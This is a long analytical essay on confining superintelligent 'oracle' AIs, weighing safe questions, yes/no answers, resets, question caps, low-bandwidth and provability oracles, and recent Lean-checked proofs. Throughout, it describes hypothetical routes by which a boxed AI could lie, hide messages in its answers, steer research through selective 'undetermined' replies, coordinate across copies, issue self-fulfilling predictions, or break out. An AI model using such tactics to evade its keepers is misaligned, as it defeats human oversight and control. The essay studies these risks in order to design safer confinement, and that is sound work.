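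Yampolskiy is now less hopeful about boxing. The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, a podcast episode from September 2026, summarises his view that boxing only gains people time, and that they should build narrow tools for particular problems instead of a general superintelligence. A narrow tool would relieve some of the pressure to loosen restrictions, because a program that can only predict protein shapes would be little more useful if its owners let it write essays or browse the web. But its owners would give up everything else a general system could have told them.

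## Limits on which questions may be asked

The keepers of a general system can get some of the safety of a narrow tool by asking it only narrow questions. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy proposed an especially strict version in which the confined AI would answer only "safe questions", meaning questions that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence.

### Two cures for cancer

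Yampolskiy gives the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which one to try first.

Suppose that exactly one of them works. A scientist who chooses blindly is equally likely to find it in three years or in six, so the average is 4.5 years. A true one-bit answer from the AI cuts this to three years and a false one raises it to six, a change of a year and a half either way. Even after a lie, people get the cure no later than they would have after an unlucky blind choice.

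If the AI is right with probability p, the average time is 6 − 3p years, so the scientist gains by following its advice whenever p is above one half. The keepers with the power station design needed much more confidence, because they had to be more than 90% sure that their AI was honest.

Yampolskiy thought this question was safe partly because a one-bit answer has little room for a hidden message. He also wanted a group of experts to review each question beforehand, and he wanted all contact with the AI to go through unintelligent programs that had no power to release it. He believed the protocol would be verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it.

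But the question about the power station passes the same tests. Engineers could work out for themselves whether the design is sound, the two answers are equally likely, and the reply is a single bit. A lie could still cost the keepers $100 billion, because they build the station on the AI's word. The scientist, by contrast, still tests the cure and discovers a lie when the trial fails. So people must not only be able to find the answer without the AI but also check it before they rely on it.

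A trial can also miss delayed harm, like that of the vaccine that did damage only after ten years. If both cures work but one has a hidden flaw of this kind, a scientist choosing at random would pick the flawed one half the time, and a hostile AI could make sure it was picked every time. This would double the risk, which is the most the AI can do with one choice between two equally likely options.

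### The Oxford rules

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules that are looser in one important way, because they let people ask for things they couldn't have found themselves. Questions should be narrow and specific, such as a request for a bulldozer design rather than a plan for the world economy. Engineers understand what a bulldozer is for, can test a new design in an empty field, and can scrap it if it disappoints. There is no second world economy on which to test a plan, and an economist who disliked one of the AI's recommendations could not easily tell whether it was a mistake, a trick or an insight.

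The rules also discourage long conversations. Keepers should ask for predictions before they ask for plans. A forecast of next year's wheat harvest doesn't commit anyone to a course of action, and anyone can later check it against the actual harvest. Some predictions are riskier, such as a forecast that a bank will fail, which could start the panic that ruins it. Keepers should act on an answer only if they can check it and can reverse the action.

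Finally, the keepers should publish their list of questions in advance and let people vote on it. This takes the choice of questions away from whoever is sitting at the terminal, and it keeps the AI from using one answer to prompt the next question. It also causes delays, since a good answer usually suggests another question and the keepers would have to publish a new list before asking it. A laboratory that spends three years testing each drug could probably tolerate the delay, but a government in the middle of a banking crisis could not.

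A more serious problem is that the rules exclude many of the questions people wanted an oracle to answer, including how to control superintelligent machines. That question is very broad, people would struggle to check the answer, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. The keepers could break it into smaller questions, such as whether a theorem about a particular design is true. But people would then have to come up with the design and decide which theorems matter, which is most of the work they hoped to hand over.

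### What speed is worth

Yampolskiy's stricter rule is open to the other half of Chalmers's complaint, that a leakproof AI is pointless. If people could have found every answer themselves, the AI only saves them time. Chalmers called Yampolskiy's article excellent and said he had little to add to its analysis, so he did not raise this objection against the rule.

Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, however, so a cure for all of it that arrived a year and a half early could save up to 15 million lives. The time saved also grows with the number of options. Suppose the scientist has twenty candidates, exactly one of which works, and can test only one at a time, with each test taking three years. A blind search takes 31.5 years on average. If the AI names the right candidate, the search takes three. If the AI names a wrong one, the scientist wastes three years and then searches the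 other nineteen, for an average total of 33 years. An honest answer saves 28.5 years and a lie adds 1.5, because a blind first guess would almost certainly have been wrong.

This is the best case for safe questions, and it shows that "only speed" is a poor description of what they offer. But it also stretches the definition of a safe question. A blind search through a thousand candidates would take about 1,500 years on average, so people could find the answer without help only in principle. A longer list of candidates makes an honest AI's answer more valuable, but it also gives a dishonest AI more freedom to depart from what people would have found. Suppose ten of the thousand would pass the trial, and one of those ten does hidden harm. A blind search would end at the harmful one a tenth of the time, while a hostile AI could pick it every time.

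Researchers now ask language models questions much like the scientist's, but about AI research rather than medicine. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) explain that the answers are useful because AI systems can generate hundreds of research ideas for a given goal, and testing them all would be too expensive. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a standard test. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked models which idea in each pair had done better.

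GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, while a much smaller model with eight billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time after training on past comparisons. The table shows how long the search for a cure would take if an adviser were as accurate as these models when choosing between the scientist's two candidates. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that skill at one task carries over to the other.

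| Adviser | Correct answers | Average time to find the cure (years) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that always lies | 0% | 6.0 |
| A coin | 50% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 4.2 |
| The small trained model | 77.1% | 3.7 |
| An AI that is always right | 100% | 3.0 |

An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), compared 25 human experts with a trained system at predicting the results of AI research. The system, which combined a version of GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding relevant papers, beat the experts by a wide margin on ideas about language processing. So evidence that leaves an expert undecided can still contain a usable hint. Yampolskiy's example depends on this, because if the available data gave no clue to which cure works, a superintelligence could only guess.

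Other tests have gone less well. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 recent models on choices between ways to continue a long task. They averaged about 51% on the research choices, hardly better than guessing. On one of the two kinds of engineering choice they averaged only 35.9%, and a scientist who followed an adviser that poor would take 4.9 years on average, longer than with no advice. The scientist loses the same time whether the AI is lying or mistaken.

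The results from Mule and colleagues suggest another reason to doubt that safe questions justify a superintelligence. Their most accurate model was small and cheap, and it could learn from thousands of past comparisons because people had already run those experiments. Questions that people can answer themselves will often come with such a record, and a narrow program may then provide much of the same speed without needing confinement. A superintelligence would presumably guess better, but its keepers would have to decide whether a few more correct guesses were worth the danger.

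### How often the odds are even

Most decisions aren't between two equally likely answers that people could check for themselves. People usually favour one option already, and the even odds in Yampolskiy's example matter more than they may seem to.

Suppose the scientist is 90% sure that the first cure is the one that works. Trying it first takes 3.3 years on average, so an AI that is always right saves less than four months. An AI that always lies sends the scientist to the wrong cure first every time, which adds 2.7 years to that average. The scientist should now follow the AI only if it is right more than 90% of the time. Yampolskiy's example uses even odds, the case in which honest advice about two options helps most and false advice hurts least, so it is well chosen but a poor guide to ordinary questions.

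Even odds may be less rare in research than elsewhere. Doctors are supposed to run a randomised trial only when experts are truly unsure which treatment is better, and they run a great many. AI researchers disagree often as well. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for work on AI safety. The researchers talked through their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Even so, they estimated that human researchers would agree on only 77% of the 92 pairs that remained. (Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.)

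Those researchers were judging which proposal was better, and an experiment may not settle that. Two research programmes can both succeed and lead to very different places, and then nobody learns whether the advice was good. In the cancer example, the trial eventually shows whether the AI told the truth. After a few dozen such answers, the scientist would know roughly how far to trust the AI, at least on questions where it had no special reason to lie. But if each trial takes three years, checking even a dozen answers could take decades. Safe questions work best where experiments are quick, which is also where a good guess saves the least time.

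That doesn't quite hold for fields where each experiment is short but there are a huge number of possible experiments. *TastyBench*, an essay on measuring how well models choose research, cites a forecast that limits on hardware and the time experiments take would lead to sharply diminishing returns in AI research unless the choice of experiments improved. In such a field, thousands of small savings could add up to a large one, but the AI would have to make thousands of choices to produce them.

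### Ten choices in a row

If the AI makes ten two-way choices about the direction of research, it selects one of 1,024 paths, even though each answer carries at most one bit and no single choice looks important.

Scientists at a virus laboratory might ask a confined AI which of two viruses to study first, then which of two proteins to examine, then which of two methods to try. People could have taken every one of these steps on their own, and reviewers might approve each question because both options are respectable. Yet after ten answers, the laboratory could have a technique for making a mild virus much more contagious. If only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers leads to that technique, scientists choosing blindly would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an AI that understood where each sequence led could guarantee that they found it.

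People can reach disastrous results without an AI, so Yampolskiy's assurance that they could have reached the same result alone is not reassuring here. People have usually avoided the worst disasters partly because nobody was trying to cause them.

An AI could also push research in one direction without planning to. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave models 80 choices between possible next steps, drawn from 19 machine learning papers. When the models departed from the papers' own proposals, they repeatedly favoured scaling up a method or making it more general. Eighty choices is a small sample, and wanting a method to work more widely is not sinister. But a slight preference that hardly matters in one decision could shape a whole field if thousands of laboratories took the same advice.

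The best reply to this objection is that the AI doesn't control the whole path. People propose both options at each step, and they can stop when they see where the work is heading. The virus laboratory example goes wrong only if the danger stays hidden until the last step or two, or if nobody looks back over the series. At every tenth question, a review panel could check where the previous nine answers have led.

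The keepers can also make some of the choices themselves. If they settle five of the ten by tossing a coin, the AI can multiply the chance of any particular path by at most 2⁵, or 32. In the laboratory's case, that limits the chance of reaching the dangerous technique to 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is still far too high for a disaster. The laboratory also loses the benefit of good advice on those five choices, which is a fairly large loss of usefulness for the safety gained.

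The risk depends heavily on the subject. Ten choices about bulldozer design are probably harmless in any order, because hardly any sequence of them would lead to catastrophe. Ten choices about viruses, or about how to build a more capable AI, could be dangerous.

Another reply concerns the AI's motives. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two oracle designs and argues that they are safe as long as the tasks remain "episodic", meaning that the AI cares only about its reward for the current question. Such an AI would gain nothing by giving a worse answer now to influence a later question. This would prevent deliberate steering, but engineers would have to give the AI exactly the right limited goal, and people proposed confinement because they doubted that anyone could do that reliably. It also wouldn't remove a preference for scaling things up that involves no intent to steer.

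### Reviewers who never see the answer

Yampolskiy's experts and the voters in the Oxford proposal all judge a question before the AI has answered it, but the danger is in the answer. Even a harmless question like "How can we make this bulldozer use less fuel?" might produce an engine design with a part that nobody understands.

Reviewers can more easily catch what the questions reveal to the AI about the people asking them. A panel that reads all the questions could notice that the last twenty, taken together, describe the laboratory's equipment in detail, even if each one seemed discreet.

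When only a few answers are possible, reviewers can assess each one by asking what would happen if it were false and people believed it. If the AI names the wrong cure, the scientist loses some time. If it wrongly calls the power station sound, the keepers lose $100 billion. Reviewers can use this test without knowing which answer is true or understanding the AI, and it distinguishes these two cases, which Yampolskiy's definition does not.

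The test also limits the damage from any single lie to an amount that the reviewers have considered and accepted. The limit depends on how well they foresee the harm a lie could do, and it may be high. Delaying a cancer cure by a year and a half could lead to as many deaths as honest advice would have prevented. But the reviewers would at least be comparing known quantities, which nobody can do with an essay from a superintelligence.

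One of the two designs in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* lets the oracle choose only from a limited set of permissible answers, so reviewers can check every answer before the AI gives one. They could examine twenty answers in an afternoon and a thousand in a few months. They could never review every possible design for a bulldozer engine, so for questions like that they would have to inspect the design after the AI had written it, when it might already be influencing them.

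## Answers of one or a few bits

Reviewers can assess every answer in advance only if the AI has few to choose from. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider limiting an oracle to the replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined". People could ask this oracle about anything, whereas Yampolskiy's protocol has equally short answers but allows only safe questions.

### What a short answer prevents

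The three authors expected persuasion to take far longer through such a channel. A typical message from the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments carried roughly 1,800 to 3,500 bits. At one answer a day, an AI with only three possible replies would need between three and six years to spell out one such message. The keepers would also have to decode its answers into letters, and they would presumably realise what they were doing.

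Independent experts could also search the record of answers for hidden messages. Suppose the AI uses ten yes-or-no answers to send ten bits to an accomplice. Each bit has an even chance of matching the true answer, so about five of the ten answers will be false. Experts who know the subject should notice this, but they will probably notice nothing if nobody can check the answers.

Very short answers also protect the keepers' computers. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that text can harm the computer that displays it. Programs that display text treat certain sequences of characters as instructions, for example to change colours, and flaws in some of these programs have let malicious text run commands on the reader's machine. Flaws in software that opens images create a similar danger. An AI that can only switch on a green or a red light cannot exploit such flaws.

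An answer of a few bits can be more persuasive than its length suggests, because the keepers supply most of the argument in their questions. Suppose a keeper asks, "Will a plague kill a billion people next year unless we connect you to the internet?" If he trusts the AI, a "yes" may move him as much as any essay. The keepers should probably ban questions about the AI's release, but that ban wouldn't cover similar questions about whether to build a factory or switch on a new machine.

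### Resetting the AI after each answer

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, suggested resetting the AI after every answer, so that each reply would come from a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions. Yampolskiy's resets would happen when the keepers moved the AI to a looser level, perhaps years apart.

This blocks plans that depend on learning from experience. The AI can't try one approach, see that it failed, and try another. It also can't keep track of its lies. If the keepers ask about the same thing twice in different words, the second copy has to guess what the first one said, and a contradiction may expose them both.

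A reset doesn't stop a plan that needs only one answer, such as saying that a flawed power station is sound, or a plan that every copy can work out on its own. Suppose the AI wants people to remain bad at detecting deception in machines. Each copy could decide to be unhelpful on that subject and expect the others to do the same, since they are the same program with the same goal. This works only if each copy cares about what happens after it has gone, because a copy that cared only about the score for its own answer would have no reason to join in.

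The keepers may also restore the AI's memory after a reset by including earlier answers in a new question. They will be tempted to do this because the twelfth question about an engine, for example, often makes sense only to someone who knows the first eleven answers. Resets therefore reduce the AI's usefulness most on complicated problems, where people most need its help.

### Splitting a big question into small ones

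Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's first objection to their own proposal was that people can split a complex question into many yes-or-no questions. This makes the oracle more useful again, but also lets more information through in total.

In the extreme case, the keepers could ask for a text one letter at a time. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any letter of the alphabet or a space, so 15,000 questions would produce a page of 3,000 characters. At one question every two seconds, a rate that would have been acceptable under the Orange Book, this takes a little over eight hours. The resulting page would give the AI as much room for manipulation as any other page it wrote.

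The keepers could split the question more safely by having an engineer design the bulldozer and ask the AI only about facts, such as whether one steel is stronger than another or whether a particular joint would crack under a given load. The engineer could test many of the answers. Even a thousand of them would leave an AI that wants to look honest little free choice, because the engineer would be doing the designing that the AI does when the keepers ask it for a design letter by letter.

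But the engineer can only arrive at a bulldozer he could think of. If the best design uses a principle unknown to engineers, he will never ask the question that leads to it. He can get such a design only by letting the AI choose more of it.

The keepers could instead cap the total number of answers. A hundred answers from the three-reply oracle carry at most 158 bits, however the keepers split their questions. The cap makes the first objection less serious but doesn't address the second.

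### Steering with "undetermined"

The second objection is that shorter answers do nothing to stop an AI from using their content to steer people. For example, an AI could redirect research by replying "undetermined" to selected questions.

Suppose a laboratory asks a confined AI about ten ways to make AI systems faster and ten ways to check what goals they have. The AI knows the answers to all twenty questions, but it answers only the ten about speed truthfully and replies "undetermined" to the rest. Every "yes" and "no" it gives is correct, and the laboratory's tests will confirm this. The researchers will move towards the subject where the AI helps, and will get better at building powerful machines without getting better at checking them.

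This kind of steering is harder to detect than lying. If the AI says that a method fails and somebody later makes it work, people know that the AI was wrong. If the AI had answered "undetermined" instead, the later success wouldn't prove that the answer was dishonest, because the AI may not have known. Experts could compare how often it gives that answer in different fields, but some fields are harder than others, and goals may well be harder to check than speed.

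The keepers could remove the third option and make the AI choose between "yes" and "no". It would then have to guess when it didn't know, and people who couldn't tell which answers were guesses would rely on them all. The keepers could instead ask for the probability that the answer is "yes" and score it once the correct answer was known. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". An AI that is 90% sure expects a penalty of 0.09 if it says so and 0.25 if it pretends to be undecided by answering 50%. This gives it a reason to reveal what it knows, as long as it cares more about its score than about influencing the research. But a probability carries more bits than a "yes" or "no".

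Even an AI whose only goal is a high score may try to influence its questioners. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers an oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers in a reasonable time. He points out that it would have an incentive to control its questioners so that they asked only simple questions. One way would be to reply "undetermined" to every difficult question, if the oracle lost little by giving that reply.

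### A proof that any yes-or-no oracle can take control?

A proof sketch on the forum LessWrong replies to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom by considering an oracle even weaker than theirs, which can say only "yes" or "no". It concludes that a superintelligent oracle of this kind, with a goal of its own, can eventually get people to carry out whatever procedure achieves that goal.

In this argument, the oracle first answers correctly for a long time to gain people's trust. At some point it works out the best procedure for achieving its goal. A finite procedure is a set of rules that can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and yes-or-no answers can spell out any such string, for instance in reply to "is the first bit 1?" The oracle encodes the string in the record of its answers. People trust it completely and plan less far ahead than it does, so they carry out the procedure without foreseeing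 the result.

This doesn't work as a proof, because a string can appear in the record without people acting on it. In a long series of coin tosses, any particular string of twenty heads and tails turns up about once in every million tosses, but nobody acts on it because nobody takes the tosses for instructions. A reader of the sketch reasonably asked why people would ever ask for the bits of an unknown procedure, let alone all of them.

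Another reader replied that a bad actor might tell the oracle he wanted a program to help him take over the world, then ask for it one bit at a time. This is a real danger, but it comes from the user, and it repeats the objection about splitting questions. It doesn't show that an oracle could get careful keepers to do the same.

Complete trust is also a very strong assumption, because if people will do whatever the oracle's answers suggest, there is little left to prove. Without that trust, the oracle risks its reputation each time it gives a false answer that somebody can check. According to the sketch, the oracle could then return to good behaviour and try again later. This is plausible if the keepers forget its false answers, but much less so if they keep records.

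Suppose the keepers have a fixed plan that settles which question they will ask after each possible series of answers, and what they will do at the end. With k yes-or-no answers, the plan can lead to at most 2ᵏ outcomes. An AI that knows the plan and is willing to lie can steer events to whichever of those outcomes it prefers, but it can't reach any other, however clever it is. If the keepers ask for a text letter by letter and will act on whatever it recommends, the AI can choose among a great many outcomes.

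Keepers can make the plan easier to inspect by fixing all the questions in advance, as a third reader suggested and the Oxford rules require. With a plan of ten questions, reviewers then have only those ten to read, whereas they may have to approve as many as 1,023 if each question can depend on the earlier answers. They still have to consider what people would do after each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, but no answer can lead to an unforeseen question.

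### The low-bandwidth oracle

All these forms of steering require an AI that wants something beyond a good score for its current answer. Armstrong's 2017 paper on safe uses of oracles tries to remove that motive and keep the answers short as well. One of its two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list that people have prepared. (The other, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would ever read what it wrote.)

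The design has a list of permissible answers, O, and a reward, R, which a program calculates automatically from what happens before a fixed deadline. The time from the question to the deadline is one episode. The oracle gives the answer o* with the highest expected reward:

o* = arg max E(R | o), over all o in O

Here E(R | o) is the oracle's expected reward if it gives answer o and people respond to that answer. Nothing that happens after the deadline affects R, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. R is calculated automatically because an oracle whose reward depended on a person's verdict could increase that reward by influencing the person.

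Armstrong considers the design safe even for a superintelligence if the list is short and the oracle receives its reward by the end of the episode, answers no other questions until then, and cares only about that episode. These limits on the oracle remove the incentive that worried Russell.

The keepers also need to be careful when using several oracles on one problem. Suppose they need a ten-bit answer and ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so the first has nothing to gain from what the second does. If they can check only the complete answer, the first oracle isn't rewarded until the second has replied. Each could then supply half of a dangerous message that gets them both released and earns them far more reward. They could do this without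 communicating if each can predict what the other will say. Reviewers might approve all 32 possible first halves and all 32 second halves without noticing that one of the 1,024 combinations was dangerous.

Low-bandwidth oracles therefore work best on questions that people can break into parts and check one at a time. If each dial of a combination lock clicks at the right number, a helper can supply the numbers one by one and the owner can confirm each as it arrives. If the lock opens only when every dial is right, the owner can't confirm any number until he has them all. Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence, such as how to run an economy, probably have answers that can be checked only as a whole.

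The oracle can influence events even when the conditions are met. People read the answer and react before the deadline, so the oracle may do best by choosing a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose the keepers list ten sound banks and ask which will fail this month. An oracle rewarded for accuracy should name the bank that its forecast is most likely to ruin. It has no hidden plan and no goal beyond this month, and its answer carries only about three bits. Reviewers could have prevented this by assessing each answer beforehand.

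### What people would ask it

Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either of his oracles. In his announcement, *Contest* (2019), he acknowledges that keeping the oracles safe makes them less useful, because people can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean.

He gives the example of a million teams seeking funding for AI safety projects. The keepers ask the oracle to name one team, and they pick a second at random. After a year they compare the two and reward the oracle if they judge that the team it named has done better. They never have to define good research for the oracle, because they can judge the results themselves.

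The example fits the design only loosely. People judge the teams, so the reward is not automatic. A list of a million names is far too long for reviewers to consider each name. The oracle also has to wait a year before it can answer anything else.

The reward is also a weak incentive to name the best team. If the results ranked all the teams exactly, the best one would beat a random rival almost every time, but a team that barely made the top 1% would still win 99% of the time. The oracle would therefore lose at most one percentage point by naming any of about ten thousand other teams instead. An oracle that cared only about its reward would still name the best team, but if its engineers had made a small mistake and it also had a slight preference about the future, it could act on that preference while giving up almost none of its reward.

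A commenter on *Contest* found a problem even for an oracle with exactly the right goal. Suppose the oracle must recommend one of several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI that is about to emerge. If that AI were not stopped, it could seize control and set the oracle's reward to the maximum. The oracle would therefore do best to recommend a different course.

For this to happen, the hostile AI would have to take over before the deadline, so the danger is much smaller with a deadline of an hour than with one of a year. It would also have to reward the oracle after taking over, when it no longer needed any help. People disagree about whether it would. In an unfinished dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, one speaker wants to ask an oracle which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI, and assumes that the oracle can't coordinate with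 future AIs. The other speaker insists that it can, and that any answer might therefore be steering the world towards a hostile AI. Nobody has shown that machines would honour such a bargain, but it seems unwise to test this with a question about the future of AI.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), two people shared the prize for the best use of a low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai proposed having it predict crime, and a contributor called William_S proposed having it criticise plans.

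Short answers suit criticism particularly well. Engineers could number the 32 steps of a plan and ask which is most likely to fail, and the oracle could answer in five bits. They would then examine that step themselves. If the step was sound, they would waste an inspection and might feel too confident about the others, but the plan would still be one that people had written and would have considered building anyway. Forecasting crime is harder, because the police would respond to the forecast. If they sent extra patrols to whichever district the oracle named, they would probably record more offences there, so scoring the oracle on recorded crime would reward it for picking the district where patrols raised the figures most.

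### The case for building one

*The AGI Containment Problem* calls its few multiple-choice questions the "strictest possible policy". It also describes running the AI in an encrypted form so that its intermediate steps mean nothing without a key. Developers would save such burdensome measures for cases that require a provable guarantee of security. The slides also point out that the lesson of the AI-box games applies only to an AI that can have a conversation with a human. That is a fair defence of short answers against the best-known evidence for persuasion, but developers could prove only how many bits such a channel carries, not how much harm those bits can do.

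Russell argues for building a restricted oracle in an emergency. The oracle can read everything people have written, through a connection that only lets information in, and it answers each question with "yes", "no" or a probability. He sees serious difficulties, because it would study its hardware and its questioners as diligently as scientists study the universe, and it would have an incentive to break out to get more computing power. Nobody has yet invented a firewall secure against ordinary humans, let alone a superintelligence.

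Russell recommends it because he thinks the alternative is worse. At a 2018 workshop at Berkeley, the organisers asked what people would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. Russell said he would persuade developers to build an oracle and put off building a general-purpose agent, which chooses its own actions in the world. Meanwhile, researchers would work on making oracles provably safe, as far as possible. He thought developers might agree because a superintelligent oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars. He also thought an oracle would almost certainly be easier to control than an agent, so researchers would have a better chance of finishing in time.

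The claim about control is hard to dispute, since an agent can do harm in most of the ways an oracle can. The claim about developers is more doubtful, because they have since built agents without first being convinced that superintelligence was certain within a decade.

The trillions of dollars are also hard to reconcile with very short answers. If each answer were worth a million dollars on average, the keepers would need a million answers to earn a trillion. Even if each answer were only a yes or no, together they could carry as much information as a book of 170 to 330 pages. If the keepers allowed only a hundred answers, each would have to be worth ten billion dollars on average, and people would be relying on the AI for decisions as large as whether to build the power station.

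Some answers could be worth that much without being so dangerous, because people would test them before relying on them. Russell gives two example questions for his oracle. One is whether an infectious organism causes Alzheimer's disease. If the oracle falsely said "yes", laboratories would spend years on an expensive search for an organism, but their failure to find one would eventually expose the lie. The other is whether banning autonomous weapons would be a good idea. Governments that acted on a false answer might not discover the mistake until they were at war.

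## Making answers safe without making them shorter

Several proposals try to make an AI's answers safe without limiting their length. Some try to reduce the AI's freedom to choose what an answer contains, and others try to remove its motive for influencing anyone. Even a thousand-page answer is no danger if the AI had no say in its contents, or no reason to care how people react to it. These proposals are the strongest reply to the tradeoff, because keepers who could rely on them would not have to trade usefulness for safety.

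### Long proofs with nothing left to choose

Mathematical proofs are the best candidates. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, nobody has to trust the proof's author, because even a hostile superintelligence can't make the checker accept a false theorem.

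A confined AI that must give a valid proof can still choose which one to give. In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jimrandomh described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay, proposes a filter that reports only whether each AI, which he calls a genie, found a proof. This scheme needs about two questions per bit, so a million-bit proof would take about two million questions.

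Christiano also described a much faster version, which lets the whole proof through at the end. The owner first finds the length of the shortest proof by repeated halving, asking whether a proof exists within half a trillion symbols, then within a quarter or three quarters of a trillion, and so on. Forty questions settle any length up to a trillion. Many proofs may share the shortest length, so the owner adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If a thousand proofs exist, ten conditions leave about one. Finding the right number of conditions takes about forty more questions. In the last round, the filter passes on the entire proof, because the genie knows only one that meets every condition.

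Eighty questions would then produce a text a trillion symbols long without the genie choosing any of it. If this worked, it would show that a long answer need not give its author much influence. But like the slow version, it fails because a genie can pretend that it has no proof. Christiano later rejected both, though he thought a companion post on how to build the bottle had "held up surprisingly well".

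In that companion post, the AI runs entirely in encrypted form, and people decrypt its output only if the output passes an automatic test. Christiano recommends this for problems with a single solution that a program can verify.

### A theorem without its proof

In Yudkowsky's provability oracle, nobody sees the AI's proof, so the AI can't pass information to people through its choice among valid proofs. People write down a theorem in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The AI sends a proof to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite.

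The answer is a single bit, but people can trust a 1 because the AI can't output it for a theorem that has no proof. An ordinary oracle's "yes" carries no such guarantee. A 0 is much less informative, since the theorem may be false or too difficult, or the AI may have withheld a proof. The AI could therefore still steer research by choosing which theorems to prove, as an oracle can by choosing when to answer "undetermined".

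Yudkowsky presents the design at the end of a dialogue in which one speaker proposes ever tighter boxes and a sceptic finds holes in them. The sceptic finally agrees that this system might work, but complains that it is useless. When the other speaker suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, the sceptic asks how the answer would save the world. Such a machine might have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but it would have advanced MIRI's own research by perhaps a month. Most of that research consists of thinking up theorems, and the researchers seldom know exactly which one they want to prove. They could let the AI suggest theorems about how to design a safe AI, but that would give it a rich output channel again, and it might hide a trap in the design.

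Calling a machine "useless" when it could advance mathematics by decades makes sense only by MIRI's standard, which was whether a tool would help prevent a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett made a similar complaint about oracles in general, in a comment on SilentCal's *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (2018). He saw no obvious question whose answer would save the world. Another reader proposed "How do I create a safe AGI?", which is a good question but isn't a mathematical statement that a machine could prove.

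### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

Christiano's essay also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something to ask a genie. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

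No readable paper came with the code. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why, which is roughly what they would have learned from a provability oracle.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In November, Sophie Huiberts and Gil Kalai described OpenAI's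 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the length of paths along the edges of high-dimensional solids. Both results have Lean versions.

All this is strong evidence that checked theorems can be worth having, but it is not evidence about safety. Nobody was confining these models as if they were hostile. Alpöge guided Claude for months, through a far wider channel than one bit per theorem, although Torres notes a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. None of the theorems obviously makes the world safer from AI, so Yudkowsky's objection still stands.

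Along with the Hirsch result, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of constraints. A provability oracle could have shown that such an algorithm exists. But people would have needed the algorithm itself to use it, and the AI would have chosen which one to supply.

Software offers a better answer to Yudkowsky. A programmer can write a program, state precisely what it should do, and ask for a proof that it does so. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers behind seL4, a well-known verified program, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and building it. Langley also points out that, at least in theory, once the statement is correct, it only matters that a proof exists, not what it contains. An output of 1, meaning that a proof exists,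 is therefore enough. The keepers could ask whether the software of a power grid, or the walls of the AI's own box, have a certain kind of flaw.

That would be a real gain in safety, even if it didn't save the world. People would still have to write the specification. In a comment on his own essay, Christiano wrote that he thought stating exactly what a large commercial program should do was much harder than any problem mathematicians or computer scientists had solved.

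### What Lean checks

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules and that the steps end in a particular formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what people think it means. Buzzard's post therefore suggests asking, before believing AI-written code, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 OpenAI results came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

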